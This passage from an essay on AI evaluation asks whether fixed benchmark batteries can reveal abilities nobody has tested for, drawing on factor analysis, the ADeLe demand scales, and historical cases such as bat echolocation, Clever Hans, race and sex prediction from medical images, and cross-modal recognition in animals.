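BenchPress can predict a model's score on a benchmark only if other models have already taken it. The prediction uses the benchmark's average, its spread and the two numbers *v*₁ and *v*₂, all of which come from those models' scores. An ability that nobody has built a test for does not appear in the matrix, so BenchPress cannot predict scores for it. The filtering narrows the range of abilities further. The original collection had 316 benchmarks, and the ones that Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed were mostly near-duplicates or tests that few models had taken. A test of an unusual ability would be likely to start in the second group.

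Every benchmark in the matrix follows the general factor, so it is reasonable to expect that a new chemistry exam would too. But an ability that nobody values or has thought of may have a much lower loading, because the 133 benchmarks are not a random sample of everything a model might be able to do. People build benchmarks for skills that they value and know how to score, and developers then work to raise their models' scores.

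Even if an evaluator knew the loadings, the specific part, *s*, would remain unknown. Two models could have the same factors and the same scores on all 133 benchmarks, while *s* for some untested ability was two standard deviations above average in one model and two below in the other. Testing more models on the same benchmarks would improve the estimates of the factors but give no information about *s*. Learning about *s* requires testing the ability itself, or another ability that shares what had seemed specific to it.

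How much this matters depends on how strongly the best combination of the battery's scores correlates with the new ability. A correlation of *r* leaves 1 − *r*² of the variance in that ability unexplained, which is 19% when *r* is 0.9 and 91% when *r* is 0.3. The table converts this to a scale like the one used for IQ, with a standard deviation of 15, and assumes that abilities follow a bell curve.

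| Correlation with the battery | Variance explained | Variance unexplained | 95% range around the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 94% | 6% | ±7 points |
| 0.9 | 81% | 19% | ±13 points |
| 0.6 | 36% | 64% | ±24 points |
| 0.3 | 9% | 91% | ±28 points |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | ±29 points |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, two models with the same predicted level of 100 could easily turn out to be at 90 and 110. At 0.3, predictions are barely better with the battery than without it. The evaluator cannot tell which row applies without first measuring the new ability in a fair number of models.

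### One capability or many?

If all benchmarks mostly measure one thing, their scores might seem likely to correlate well with the next ability too. Whether they do measure one thing is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Kearns explains two standard requirements. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and they should do so more strongly than either correlates with scores on a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally well with every other, the scores give no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from general skill at benchmarks.

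Kearns analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores, and found that an ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor that mostly reflected model size. He then built a statistical model that allowed for measurement error and in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than those from an earlier method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size.

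Developers no longer publish the sizes of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by the twelve benchmarks, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from the scores, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, though with only 96 configurations the true drop could be anything from zero to about 33 percentage points. Much of what looks like general ability may therefore reflect newer models being better at most things people test. That trend partly reflects what developers tried to improve, so an ability they never aimed at might not have improved with the rest.

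Zhu also asked whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something the other eleven in the battery do not, and got opposite answers from two reasonable tests. The standard rule for counting factors found only one in the whole battery. But when he predicted each of the four from the other eleven, three factors explained 80.8% of the variance, compared with 77.1% for a simple average of the scores. The advantage is small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Still, it suggests that a battery can contain a weak second dimension that the standard rule does not detect.

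The 80.8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, which gives a real case to compare with the table. About 19% of the variance in these scores remained unexplained, even though the prediction could draw on eleven other benchmarks, three of them also about paid work. Some of that 19% is noise. The prediction also had to learn from other configurations' scores on the target benchmark, so it depended on an existing column of scores as much as BenchPress does. Zhu writes that a benchmark of something the battery does not yet represent requires an external criterion, meaning evidence from outside the battery.

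Counting factors doesn't settle how many capabilities there are either. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found one, three and eight factors, depending on the models, the benchmarks and the rule for when to stop adding factors. The ADeLe Team, researchers who favour a different approach, give a deeper reason for such disagreements, which is that factor analysis finds only abilities in which the tested models differ. An ability that nearly all of them have, or nearly all lack, explains little of the variation in scores, so no factor appears for it. The first model to acquire a new ability would therefore barely affect the analysis, even if a few test items happened to require it.

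### Rating items by what they demand

Information other than scores can also help predict how a model will do on a test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict missing scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.50 when they showed them. With the names, GPT-5.5 could use what it knew about the content of each benchmark, though it may also have remembered some published results.

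ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a systematic method that starts from the content of test items rather than the scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, each with a written guide for rating how much of one kind of demand an item makes, from 0 for none to "5+" for the highest levels. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. For example, a classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

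A language model applied the guides to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, after checks showed that its ratings agreed with human ones. An evaluator profiles a new model by giving it these items and plotting how its success rate falls as the demand on each scale rises. Suppose there were only four scales, and a model had levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on them. It would probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item requires level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2.

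This avoids one limit of BenchPress, because an evaluator can rate a task that no model has attempted and compare its demands with a model's profile. The ADeLe Team report how well such predictions separated successes from failures for 15 models. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new items from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks left out of the predictor's training data entirely. The models are now old, the newest being OpenAI's o1 and small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the modest drop suggests that much of what makes one text task hard also makes others hard.

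*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that a model's ADeLe profile also stays the same when evaluators add new models, whereas its position on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can shift because researchers fit the scale to a whole collection of models and benchmarks.

The ratings also show that tests often measure something other than what their designers intended. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those the items could measure. For nine of the benchmarks, the two lists had nothing in common. This makes the benchmarks' labels unreliable, but it also means that existing scores can contain information about untargeted abilities, and an evaluator can extract that information by rating the items again.

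### Can human scales represent an ability humans lack?

The 18 scales come largely from the study of human minds. Zhou and colleagues based them on a taxonomy that draws on human psychology, comparative cognition (the study of how different species think) and AI, and that is meant to be understandable to people. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to choose smaller sets of test items, lists psychological abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension and spatial reasoning, and school subjects such as natural science and social science.

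Such scales have no upper limit, so they can represent an ability that people have to a lesser degree. A model that can follow a logical argument far too long for any person would get a very high level for logical reasoning. The ADeLe Team also argue that a moderate number of basic capabilities may underlie all cognitive tasks in people, animals and machines. If they are right, a skill that looks alien might be an unfamiliar combination of ordinary demands, and the scales would cover it even though nobody had thought of it.

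That argument is less convincing for an ability that depends on a new kind of input. A test item might require a model to identify which of two ultrasonic recordings contains the echo of a moth. The question is short and answering it takes no reasoning and hardly any knowledge, so the item would get low ratings on nearly every scale. ADeLe would then predict that most models will answer correctly. But any model without access to the ultrasonic part of the signal would have to guess. None of the 18 scales covers ultrasonic hearing, or even ordinary hearing, which Zhou and colleagues left out because the scales were for language models.

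Mahran's axiom applies to the scales much as it does to an evaluator. Two items with the same ratings get the same prediction, even if they differ in a demand that no scale covers and a model always passes one and fails the other. Researchers can add a scale, and Zhou and colleagues invite others to do so, but someone must first suspect that the demand exists. The new scale is also hard to check. Zhou and colleagues tested their automatic ratings against human judgement, which is little help when people cannot perceive what makes one item harder than another.

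A wrong prediction could still be a clue that the scales miss an ability. If most models fail an item that looks easy on every scale, and one model keeps passing it, something outside the scales probably explains the result. The answer key might be wrong, or the one model might have seen the answer in its training data. If an evaluator rules out both, a missing ability scale becomes a serious possibility, even if nobody can yet say what it should measure. But this works only if the battery already contains the item and a correct answer for it, and people do not usually write test questions that they have no way of answering.

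## How have abilities been found that no human observer shared?

Researchers can establish that an ability exists by observing its results, even if they can't perceive what it depends on. For almost 150 years, naturalists had evidence that bats needed their ears to fly in the dark, but nobody could hear what the bats heard. More recently, AI models have learned to answer questions about medical images that specialists cannot answer by eye.

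### Spallanzani's bats

A textbook supplement from Oxford University Press describes how the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani tried in 1793 to find out which sense bats use to navigate. He first put hoods over the bats' heads, and they flew into walls, which suggested that they navigated by sight. But bats that he had blinded flew normally and still caught insects. The first result was misleading because a hood covers more than the eyes.

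Spallanzani then tested the ears. Plugging a bat's ears might disturb its flight by causing pain or adding weight, even if bats did not navigate by hearing. He therefore put wax-filled brass tubes in some bats' ears and hollow brass tubes in others. Both groups had metal in their ears, but sound could pass only through the hollow tubes. The bats with hollow tubes flew normally, and the others were disoriented. Spallanzani concluded, correctly, that bats need their ears but not their eyes to find their way in the dark. Louis Jurine of Geneva confirmed this in 1794, when he plugged bats' ear canals and they collided with obstacles.

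Few people believed them. As far as anyone could tell, the bats made no sound except for the fluttering of their wings, so it was unclear what their ears could be for. According to the Oxford University Press account, people at the time did not understand sound as a wave, so they could not conceive of a sound too high for humans to hear. They also had no general idea that animals might have senses people lack. Georges Cuvier, the leading naturalist of the day, thought bats navigated by touch, and his authority seems to have discouraged research for about a century.

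Alexander von Humboldt entered a cave in Venezuela and heard oilbirds clicking as they flew in the dark. The birds navigate by echoes, as bats do, but at frequencies people can hear. *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets* suggests that this observation could have solved, about 135 years earlier, the puzzle of how bats navigate. Spallanzani died in 1799, too soon to make the connection, and nobody else made it.

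All four links of a measurement channel existed for the bats' success at avoiding obstacles in the dark. The obstacles were the input, the flight was the output, and any observer could write down whether a bat hit something. There was no channel for the calls and echoes the bats relied on, so Spallanzani could show that they needed hearing but not what they heard.

### An instrument that first gave the wrong answer

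In 1908 the American zoologist Walter Hahn made the flight test more exact by stretching wires across a room and counting how often bats hit them. He too found that they needed their ears. Four years later the inventor Hiram Maxim proposed that bats listen for echoes of their own wingbeats. Bats do listen for echoes, but wingbeats are too low-pitched to reflect well from small objects. In 1920 Hamilton Hartridge, a British physiologist, suggested that bats use high-pitched calls instead. As *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* points out, nobody could test this idea until someone built a detector for ultrasound, which is sound too high-pitched for humans to hear.

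George Washington Pierce, a physics professor at Harvard, had built an ultrasound detector and was using it to study grasshoppers. Griffin (1998), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, recalls that as a student he asked Pierce whether it might respond to bats. It clicked and rattled whenever the bats were active, because they were making very loud sounds well above the range of human hearing. According to the Oxford University Press account, a little brown bat's call has about as much sound energy as a jet taking off 100 metres away.

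But when the bats flew around the room, Pierce and Griffin detected hardly any calls. If bats stopped calling in flight, the calls could not be guiding them. So in 1938 Pierce and Griffin reported that bats produce ultrasound but did not claim that bats use it to navigate.

Griffin later worked out what had gone wrong with a fellow student, Robert Galambos. A bat's call travels forward in a narrow beam, and the detector picked up sound from only a narrow range of directions. To hear a flying bat reliably, they had to point the detector straight at it as it approached. The first flight tests had produced a false negative, even though Pierce and Griffin had the right instrument and their subject was using the ability the whole time.

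The calls detected in flight might still have been signals to other bats rather than a means of navigation. In 1939 Griffin repeated Hahn's obstacle tests and found that blindfolded bats could dodge wires one millimetre thick, while bats with impaired hearing became disoriented. Galambos recorded electrical responses to sound from bats' inner ears at frequencies up to 90 kHz, more than four times the upper limit for people. Griffin and Galambos then tied bats' mouths shut and sealed them. These bats could hear normally but were completely disoriented until a small crack opened in the seal. So the bats needed both to call and to hear, as they would if they navigated by echoes.

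The Dutch zoologist Sven Dijkgraaf reached the same conclusion independently during the German occupation, without any ultrasound equipment. He repeated many of Spallanzani's experiments and noticed very faint ticking sounds as bats flew past. A careful listener could therefore hear a trace of the signal from Spallanzani's "silent" bats.

The wire-avoidance tests that Griffin and Galambos published in 1941 showed only part of what bats could do with echolocation. Griffin thought of it as a way to avoid collisions, and assumed that the echoes from a small insect would be too faint to be useful. His attempts to get bats to catch insects in the laboratory had also failed. In 1951 he took a better microphone outdoors and recorded wild bats hunting. As they chased insects, they made the same rapid buzz of calls that laboratory bats made when avoiding wires, suggesting that they used echolocation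 to hunt as well.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye clinics routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) investigated whether these photographs also contain signs of heart disease risk. They trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict several risk factors at once, including age, blood pressure, smoking and sex.

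They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 patients from an American eye-screening service. For sex, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97 in both groups. On this measure, which the ADeLe Team also used for their predictions, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex by looking at retinal images. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites perceptual tests in which they did no better than chance.

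The networks predicted some traits much better than others. Their age predictions were off by 3.3 years on average in the British group, compared with 7.1 years from always guessing the average age. For body-mass index, their average error was 3.29 points, only slightly better than the 3.62 points from guessing the average. This weak result makes the result for sex more credible, because a general flaw in the procedure, such as the same patients appearing in both the training and test data, would probably have improved the body-mass predictions too.

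To find out which parts of the image mattered, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that produce heat maps. Ophthalmologists looked at maps for 100 images per task without knowing what each network was predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Later studies differ on the location. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one network that relied on the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision, and another that relied on the optic disc. The first network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. A heat map shows which part of the image a network used, but not which feature it used there.

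*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes an attempt to use such maps to suggest specific anatomical differences between male and female retinas that people could then look for. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) started instead with 42 features that people can define, such as the angles of blood vessels and the colour around the optic disc, and combined them in a statistical model. On average, women had more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea and greener tissue around the disc. The model reached an AUC of about 0.80 in adults over 40, well short of 0.97. The populations differed, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the 42 features leave out. Yamashita and colleagues write that the features responsible for the networks' performance remain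 elusive.

### Telling recorded race from an X-ray

Earlier studies had found that AI systems for reading chest X-rays were less accurate for some racial groups, even when the systems were given only the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, suspected that this might be because the systems could recognise a patient's race. Radiologists generally believed that this was almost impossible for a person, though Gichoya and colleagues report this as a belief, not a test result. They used each patient's self-reported race and defined race as a social, political and legal category rather than a biological one.

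Their three main collections of chest X-rays covered about 209,000 patients and 680,000 images. They trained standard image networks to classify patients as Asian, Black or White. On X-rays, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and it stayed high when they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another. Networks for other kinds of images reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The mammogram figure may underestimate what is possible, since *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* later reported 0.95 on different mammograms.

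Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks were predicting race from body size, disease or other known variables. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and breast density combined with age also gave 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while the image networks for the same collection scored above 0.95. Performance also stayed high among patients with no recorded disease, and when the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the image to remove information about bone density. When they trained a network on data balanced for disease, however, the AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may therefore explain some of the performance, or the balanced dataset may have been too small to train a good network.

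They also damaged the images to see when the signal would disappear:

- **Resolution.** The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or larger. It fell below that size, but was still better than chance at 4 by 4.
- **Noise and blur.** Noisy images gave 0.74 to 0.80, and blurred ones 0.64 to 0.72.
- **Cropping.** In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for almost the same performance as the whole.
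- **Filtering.** A low-pass filter removes fine detail and leaves broad shapes, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks kept working after heavy filtering of either kind. Some of the high-pass images looked so featureless that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

No single region or type of detail was essential. One would expect this if many weak cues are spread across the image, because removing any one leaves enough of the others.

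### What are the networks detecting?

Several later studies have found only part of the cause. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced nearly 300,000 X-rays to counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey, discarding the pixels' positions. The counts alone predicted race with an AUC of up to 0.77. Differences in how technicians set up the machine could explain this, so they also trained networks on whole images from a single model of scanner, with similar exposure and voltage settings. The AUC was still 0.99. Overall brightness therefore contains part of the signal, but those settings do not explain the rest.

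Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, studied MRI scans of the heart from 218 Black and 218 White people, matched for age and sex. A network identified race from the scans with 95.9% accuracy. Differences between hospitals could not explain this, because all the scans came from one site. Accuracy was still 91.3% when the researchers blurred the heart, but fell to 55.4% when they cropped the image tightly around the heart, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Heat maps mostly highlighted fat under the skin and other tissue outside the heart, or imaging artefacts, such as faint repeated echoes of the skin and fat layers.

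The heart itself may still contain information about race, despite the 55.4% result on cropped scans. When Lee and colleagues gave the network only outlines of the heart's chambers, drawn by hand by experts, it was right 74.2% of the time. The outlines also showed where the heart lay within the frame, which cropping removes, so position may explain the difference. But the network was trained on only a few hundred people, so it may also have missed a weak signal in the cropped scans.

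Other evidence points to medical practice rather than anatomy. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes in words how they differ. They applied it to X-rays that a network had confidently labelled as coming from White or Asian patients. The leading differences included the placement of breathing tubes and implanted ports for giving medicine, and the Asian patients' images more often looked normal. They conclude that factors unrelated to biology largely drive the prediction of race.

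That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. The network they examined was right about 75% of the time on a three-way choice, so it may have relied on cruder cues than the much stronger networks of Gichoya and colleagues. RadDiff is also limited to differences it can describe in words. It draws on models trained on medical images and doctors' reports on them, so it would probably miss a difference that no doctor has described. Such a difference could explain why radiologists cannot do the task.

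The type of image matters too. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, even across hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly between hospitals. The networks seemed to predict race by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the patient population.

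A network that can learn to identify race will not necessarily do so when it is trained for something else. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze them, and then trained a small extra component to predict race from what the networks had extracted. The AUC was only 0.64, or 0.62 on X-rays from a different hospital. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the 0.62 to 0.59 with almost no loss in diagnostic accuracy, which again suggests that some of the signal lies outside the lungs. But cropping made no difference at the original hospital.

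The cause probably differs between kinds of scan and between hospitals, and no study has yet fully explained the performance on chest X-rays. The evidence for the ability is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it, as was true for bats between 1793 and 1941.

### How a label supplied the scoring rule

A radiologist cannot tell from an X-ray whether a network's answer of "Asian" is right. Gichoya and colleagues could score that answer because the hospital had already asked patients their race. Poplin and colleagues likewise had each patient's sex on file. In both cases, a recorded label supplied the missing scoring rule, as did the numbers that a colleague who could see the colours wrote on the backs of the cards for the colour-blind evaluator.

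Unlike in the card example, the researchers used the label to train the networks as well as to score them. They therefore showed that the images contain enough information to identify sex or race and that an ordinary network can learn to extract it, not that existing systems already had this ability. Sutariya and Petersen's experiment begins to address the separate question of whether a network picks up such an ability while learning another task.

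Labels cover only what someone has recorded. Retinal photographs might divide people cleanly into two groups that correspond to nothing in any medical record. A network might separate those groups perfectly, but the data would contain no labels to train it or check its answers.

### When the answer key was wrong

Joy Milne, a retired Scottish nurse, noticed that her husband had developed a musky smell more than ten years before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease. She connected the smell to the disease only when they went to a support group and she found that other patients smelled the same. In 2012 she asked about the smell at a public talk by Tilo Kunath, a Parkinson's researcher at the University of Edinburgh.

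Kunath arranged a test with T-shirts that six people with Parkinson's and six people without it had worn. Milne smelled each shirt without knowing whose it was. She identified all six patients but said that one of the other six people also had the disease, so she got 11 out of 12 right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 0.3% of the time. Within a year, the person she had apparently got wrong told Kunath that doctors had diagnosed them with Parkinson's.

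The test had counted a correct answer as a mistake, because the answer key was a list of diagnoses and Milne could detect the disease before doctors could. On the day of the test, an early detection and a false alarm would have produced the same score. Correcting the score required a later diagnosis and a record of her answer for each shirt, not only her total.

The researchers could not smell what Milne smelled, so they looked for a chemical measure. In 2019 a team led by Perdita Barran at the University of Manchester reported that people with Parkinson's had unusual levels of several compounds in their sebum, the oily substance on the skin. Milne had helped guide the search by sniffing the vapours as a machine separated them, and an instrument could then detect the difference without her.

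### When the answers were right for another reason

Milne's test marked a real ability as an error, whereas the horse Clever Hans passed tests of an ability he did not have. In Berlin around 1904, his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, showed him to crowds, and Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read and tell the time by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for deliberate tricks and found none. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was not there.

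Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. In one test, two people each whispered a number to Hans, so neither knew the sum. Hans nearly always answered correctly when the questioner knew the answer, and usually failed when nobody present did. He also did badly when large blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Hans therefore needed to see someone who knew the answer, which a horse doing arithmetic would not need.

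Pfungst eventually found that Hans was responding to small movements by the questioners. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose very slightly, and he stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst could make Hans start and stop by making the movements on purpose. He also took the horse's place in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while people thought of a number, and could usually tell from their heads when to stop.

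The arithmetic test had revealed an ability that nobody was looking for. Hans could read human movements so small that the people making them were unaware of them. In the terms used earlier, this was an untargeted ability with a strong influence on every item. But the total score was consistent with either arithmetic or reading movements, and asking more sums in the same way would only have strengthened the mistaken case for arithmetic. The scores helped to distinguish the two explanations once some questioners knew the answers and others did not.

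AI researchers often call it a "Clever Hans" effect when a model gets right answers from an unintended cue. A network that identified race from the position of a breathing tube would be an example. It really could sort the images, just as Hans could stop at the right number. But it might fail at a hospital where doctors place the tubes differently, and its success would tell us little about how patients' bodies differ.

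### Which steps can a fixed battery supply?

These discoveries have several steps in common, though not all of them took the steps in the same order.

| Case | What people noticed first | Explanations they tested | What made the hidden part measurable | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bats | Safe flight in the dark | Sight, discomfort from ear tubes | An ultrasound detector | Wire tests with ears plugged or mouths sealed |
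| Sex from retinas | Nothing | Known anatomical features (later studies) | Sex in patient records | Patients the network had not seen |
| Race from X-rays | Unequal accuracy in diagnosis | Body size, disease, bone and breast density | Self-reported race | X-rays from other hospitals |
| Parkinson's smell | One woman's observation | Knowing who the patient was | Diagnoses, then chemical analysis | Shirts from unnamed wearers |
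| Clever Hans | Correct answers | Deliberate tricks, arithmetic | Questioners who did not know the answer | Making the head movements on purpose |

A fixed battery can produce an unexplained success, but only if it includes an item on which the unknown ability makes a difference that the evaluators can score. For example, if the battery happens to include flying through a dark room full of wires, a bat will pass, and the evaluators will have a result to explain even if none of them has heard of ultrasound.

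Ruling out explanations is harder for a fixed battery. Designers can build in controls, such as hollow tubes alongside wax-filled ones, or questioners who do not know the answers, but each control tests an explanation that somebody has already thought of. Griffin and Galambos sealed the bats' mouths because they had just detected calls in flight, and Pfungst moved his head on purpose because he had seen other people move theirs. They chose these tests in response to earlier results, which is impossible when every item is fixed in advance.

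New instruments and labels also usually come from outside the battery. Pierce built his detector to study other sounds, and hospitals recorded patients' race and sex for their own purposes. A battery's archive may still be useful once the missing instrument or label becomes available. Many of the X-rays that Gichoya and colleagues used were already in public collections, so they could use existing images to study a new question.

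A fixed battery is well suited to the final check of a specific hypothesis. The shirt test was convincing because it used unseen items, hidden answers and a rule chosen in advance. These features also protect against a researcher who wants a striking result and keeps adjusting the test until one appears. So a fixed battery is most useful at the end of a discovery, and at the beginning if its items happen to pick up the ability.

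These cases cannot show how often the process succeeds, because an ability that nobody discovers leaves no case history. Each case also had some unusual advantage. Bats use echolocation to navigate, which people can watch. If they had used ultrasound only to recognise their relatives, Spallanzani would have had nothing to explain. Milne happened to live with a patient, and later put her question to a scientist willing to test her. Hans performed in public for years, which attracted a psychologist with the patience to work out what he was doing.

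## Can a test in one sense reveal an ability in another?

Bats that dodge wires in the dark must detect the wires, but their flight reveals little about what else they perceive, such as a wire's shape. Researchers can study such questions with cross-modal matching, in which the subject examines an object through one sense and then tries to pick it out through another. Success is an example of cross-modal transfer, which means applying what was learned or perceived through one sense when using another.

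*Object recognition via echoes* describes how some blind people click their tongues and learn about nearby objects from the echoes. Suppose such a person clicks at an object behind a thin screen, then feels two objects on a table and hands over the one that seems to match. A sighted evaluator may hear nothing useful in the echoes, but knows what is behind the screen and can see which object the person chose. If nobody gave hints, a long run of correct choices would be strong evidence, as in the test with the red and green balls, that the echoes carry information about the objects and that the person can use it.

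### Dolphins

Dolphins suit this kind of test because they can echolocate and also see fairly well in both water and air. *Dolphins can immediately recognize complex shapes across the senses* (Pack and Herman, 1996) describes experiments in which a dolphin matched objects between the two senses. The researchers tested echolocation by putting the object underwater in a box behind opaque Plexiglas, which blocks sight but lets sound through. They tested vision by showing the object in air, where a dolphin's echolocation does not work, or on a television screen.

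In their first study, the dolphin recognised 16 shapes, tested in eight pairs, without having to learn how each shape looked and sounded. They then made 25 new pairings from these shapes and counted only the first two trials with each. The dolphin was right on 49 of 50 trials from echolocation to vision and 44 of 50 from vision to echolocation. Guessing between two objects would get about 25 right, and would reach 44 about once in 60 million sets of 50 trials.

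By then, however, the shapes were familiar and only the pairings were new. Harley and DeLong (2008) review this work in *Echoic Object Recognition by the Bottlenose Dolphin* and note that the dolphin, Elele, did worse with objects she had not previously examined within a single sense, beating chance on only two of four such pairs.

Elele might also have learned which echo goes with which appearance, as people learn that a certain smell goes with roses although the smell doesn't resemble the flower. Harley, Putman and Roitblat (2003), in *Bottlenose dolphins perceive object features through echolocation*, designed an experiment to distinguish learned associations from recognition. Their dolphin, Toby, worked with 54 unfamiliar junk objects in 18 sets of three. He usually got a fish for choosing the object he had just examined through the other sense. But in six of the sets, the researchers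 switched the correct answers for two of the objects. In one of these sets, he got a fish for choosing a pumpkin after examining a corkscrew, and the corkscrew after examining the pumpkin.

On swap trials, Toby chose the identical object 498 times out of 672 (74%) and the rewarded object only 90 times (13%), where chance was 33%. If he had simply been learning associations, he should have learned the swaps as easily as the true matches. His choices are unusually good evidence that he recognised the objects, because he kept choosing the true match even though he missed out on fish by doing so.

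It is less clear what he recognised. Pack and Herman concluded that echolocation gives dolphins a representation of an object's whole shape. Harley and DeLong find little evidence for such a picture-like representation. A dolphin might use echolocation to detect a single feature, such as a sharp angle or more material at one end, and then look for that feature by eye. With only two or three objects to choose from, one feature could be enough. But the dolphin would still have to extract the feature from echoes and recognise it by sight, which is a narrower ability to match objects across senses.

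### Fish and bumblebees

People can hear slowed-down recordings of dolphin echoes, but the electric sense of the elephantnose fish is harder to imagine. The fish produces weak electric pulses from an organ near its tail, and nearby objects distort the resulting field. Receptors in its skin detect the distortions, which depend on an object's shape, size, location and electrical properties.

The University of Bonn's *Small brain* (2016) describes an experiment by Sarah Schumacher and colleagues with ten of these fish. Each fish chose between two openings, one with a sphere behind it and the other with a cuboid, and got insect larvae for choosing the right shape. The researchers tested vision alone by using objects with the same electrical properties as the water, which the electric sense could not detect. They tested the electric sense alone by turning off the lights. Fish that had learned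 the shapes through one sense recognised them through the other, in both directions. The researchers could tell this from which opening a fish swam through, even though they could not perceive an electric image themselves.

Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020), in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, ran a similar experiment with about 40 bumblebees. Some learned to tell cubes from spheres by touch in darkness, and others learned by sight, with a barrier that kept them from touching the objects. One shape held sugar water and the other bitter quinine. Each group could then tell the shapes apart using only the other sense. Chance performance was again 50%.

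Solvi and colleagues conclude that bees must have internal representations of shape that do not belong to any one sense. It is still uncertain how rich these representations are. In an earlier study, *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, bees that had learned an arrangement of scented holes preferred the same arrangement when they saw it. The researchers watched how the bees moved while learning, and doubted that the bees explored the patterns thoroughly enough to build up a representation of the whole arrangement, as a person does when feeling for a clothes peg in a bag. Some simpler feature common to both patterns may have been enough.

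### Ruling out other explanations

A matching test works only if the subject gets its information from the intended sense, and senses can be hard to separate. Elephantnose fish also have a lateral line, an organ that detects water movement. In a follow-up study, *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*, Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017) ran separate controls to check that the fish were not using it. They made the objects for the visual tests from red jelly that conducted electricity about as well as the tank water. For the electric tests, they worked in the dark and hid metal objects inside cubes of the same jelly, so the outer surfaces felt alike.

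As with Clever Hans, whoever presents the choices should not know which one is right. The apparatus may also provide cues, which a control group can help detect. *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees* reports that bees learned to pick out rewarding artificial flowers when a visual pattern marked them, while bees in a control group did not. If an accidental smell had distinguished the rewarding flowers, the control group should have learned to pick them out too.

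A subject could also succeed by learning the association during the test. If it gets a reward for each correct match, it may learn this within a few trials, so Pack and Herman counted only the first two. Schumacher and colleagues neither rewarded nor punished their fish during test trials. The subject must also never have perceived the test objects through both senses at once, or it could have learned the association before the test.

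The more combinations of objects the researchers try, the harder it is for a single feature to explain every success. Offering more choices also helps, because with only two, the subject can reject one object and take the other without having recognised it.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux wrote to John Locke about a person born blind who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If this person suddenly gained sight, could they tell by looking which was which? Molyneux and Locke both thought not, and George Berkeley later agreed. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* quotes Berkeley's view that a newly sighted person receives a "new set of ideas, perfectly distinct and different from the former".

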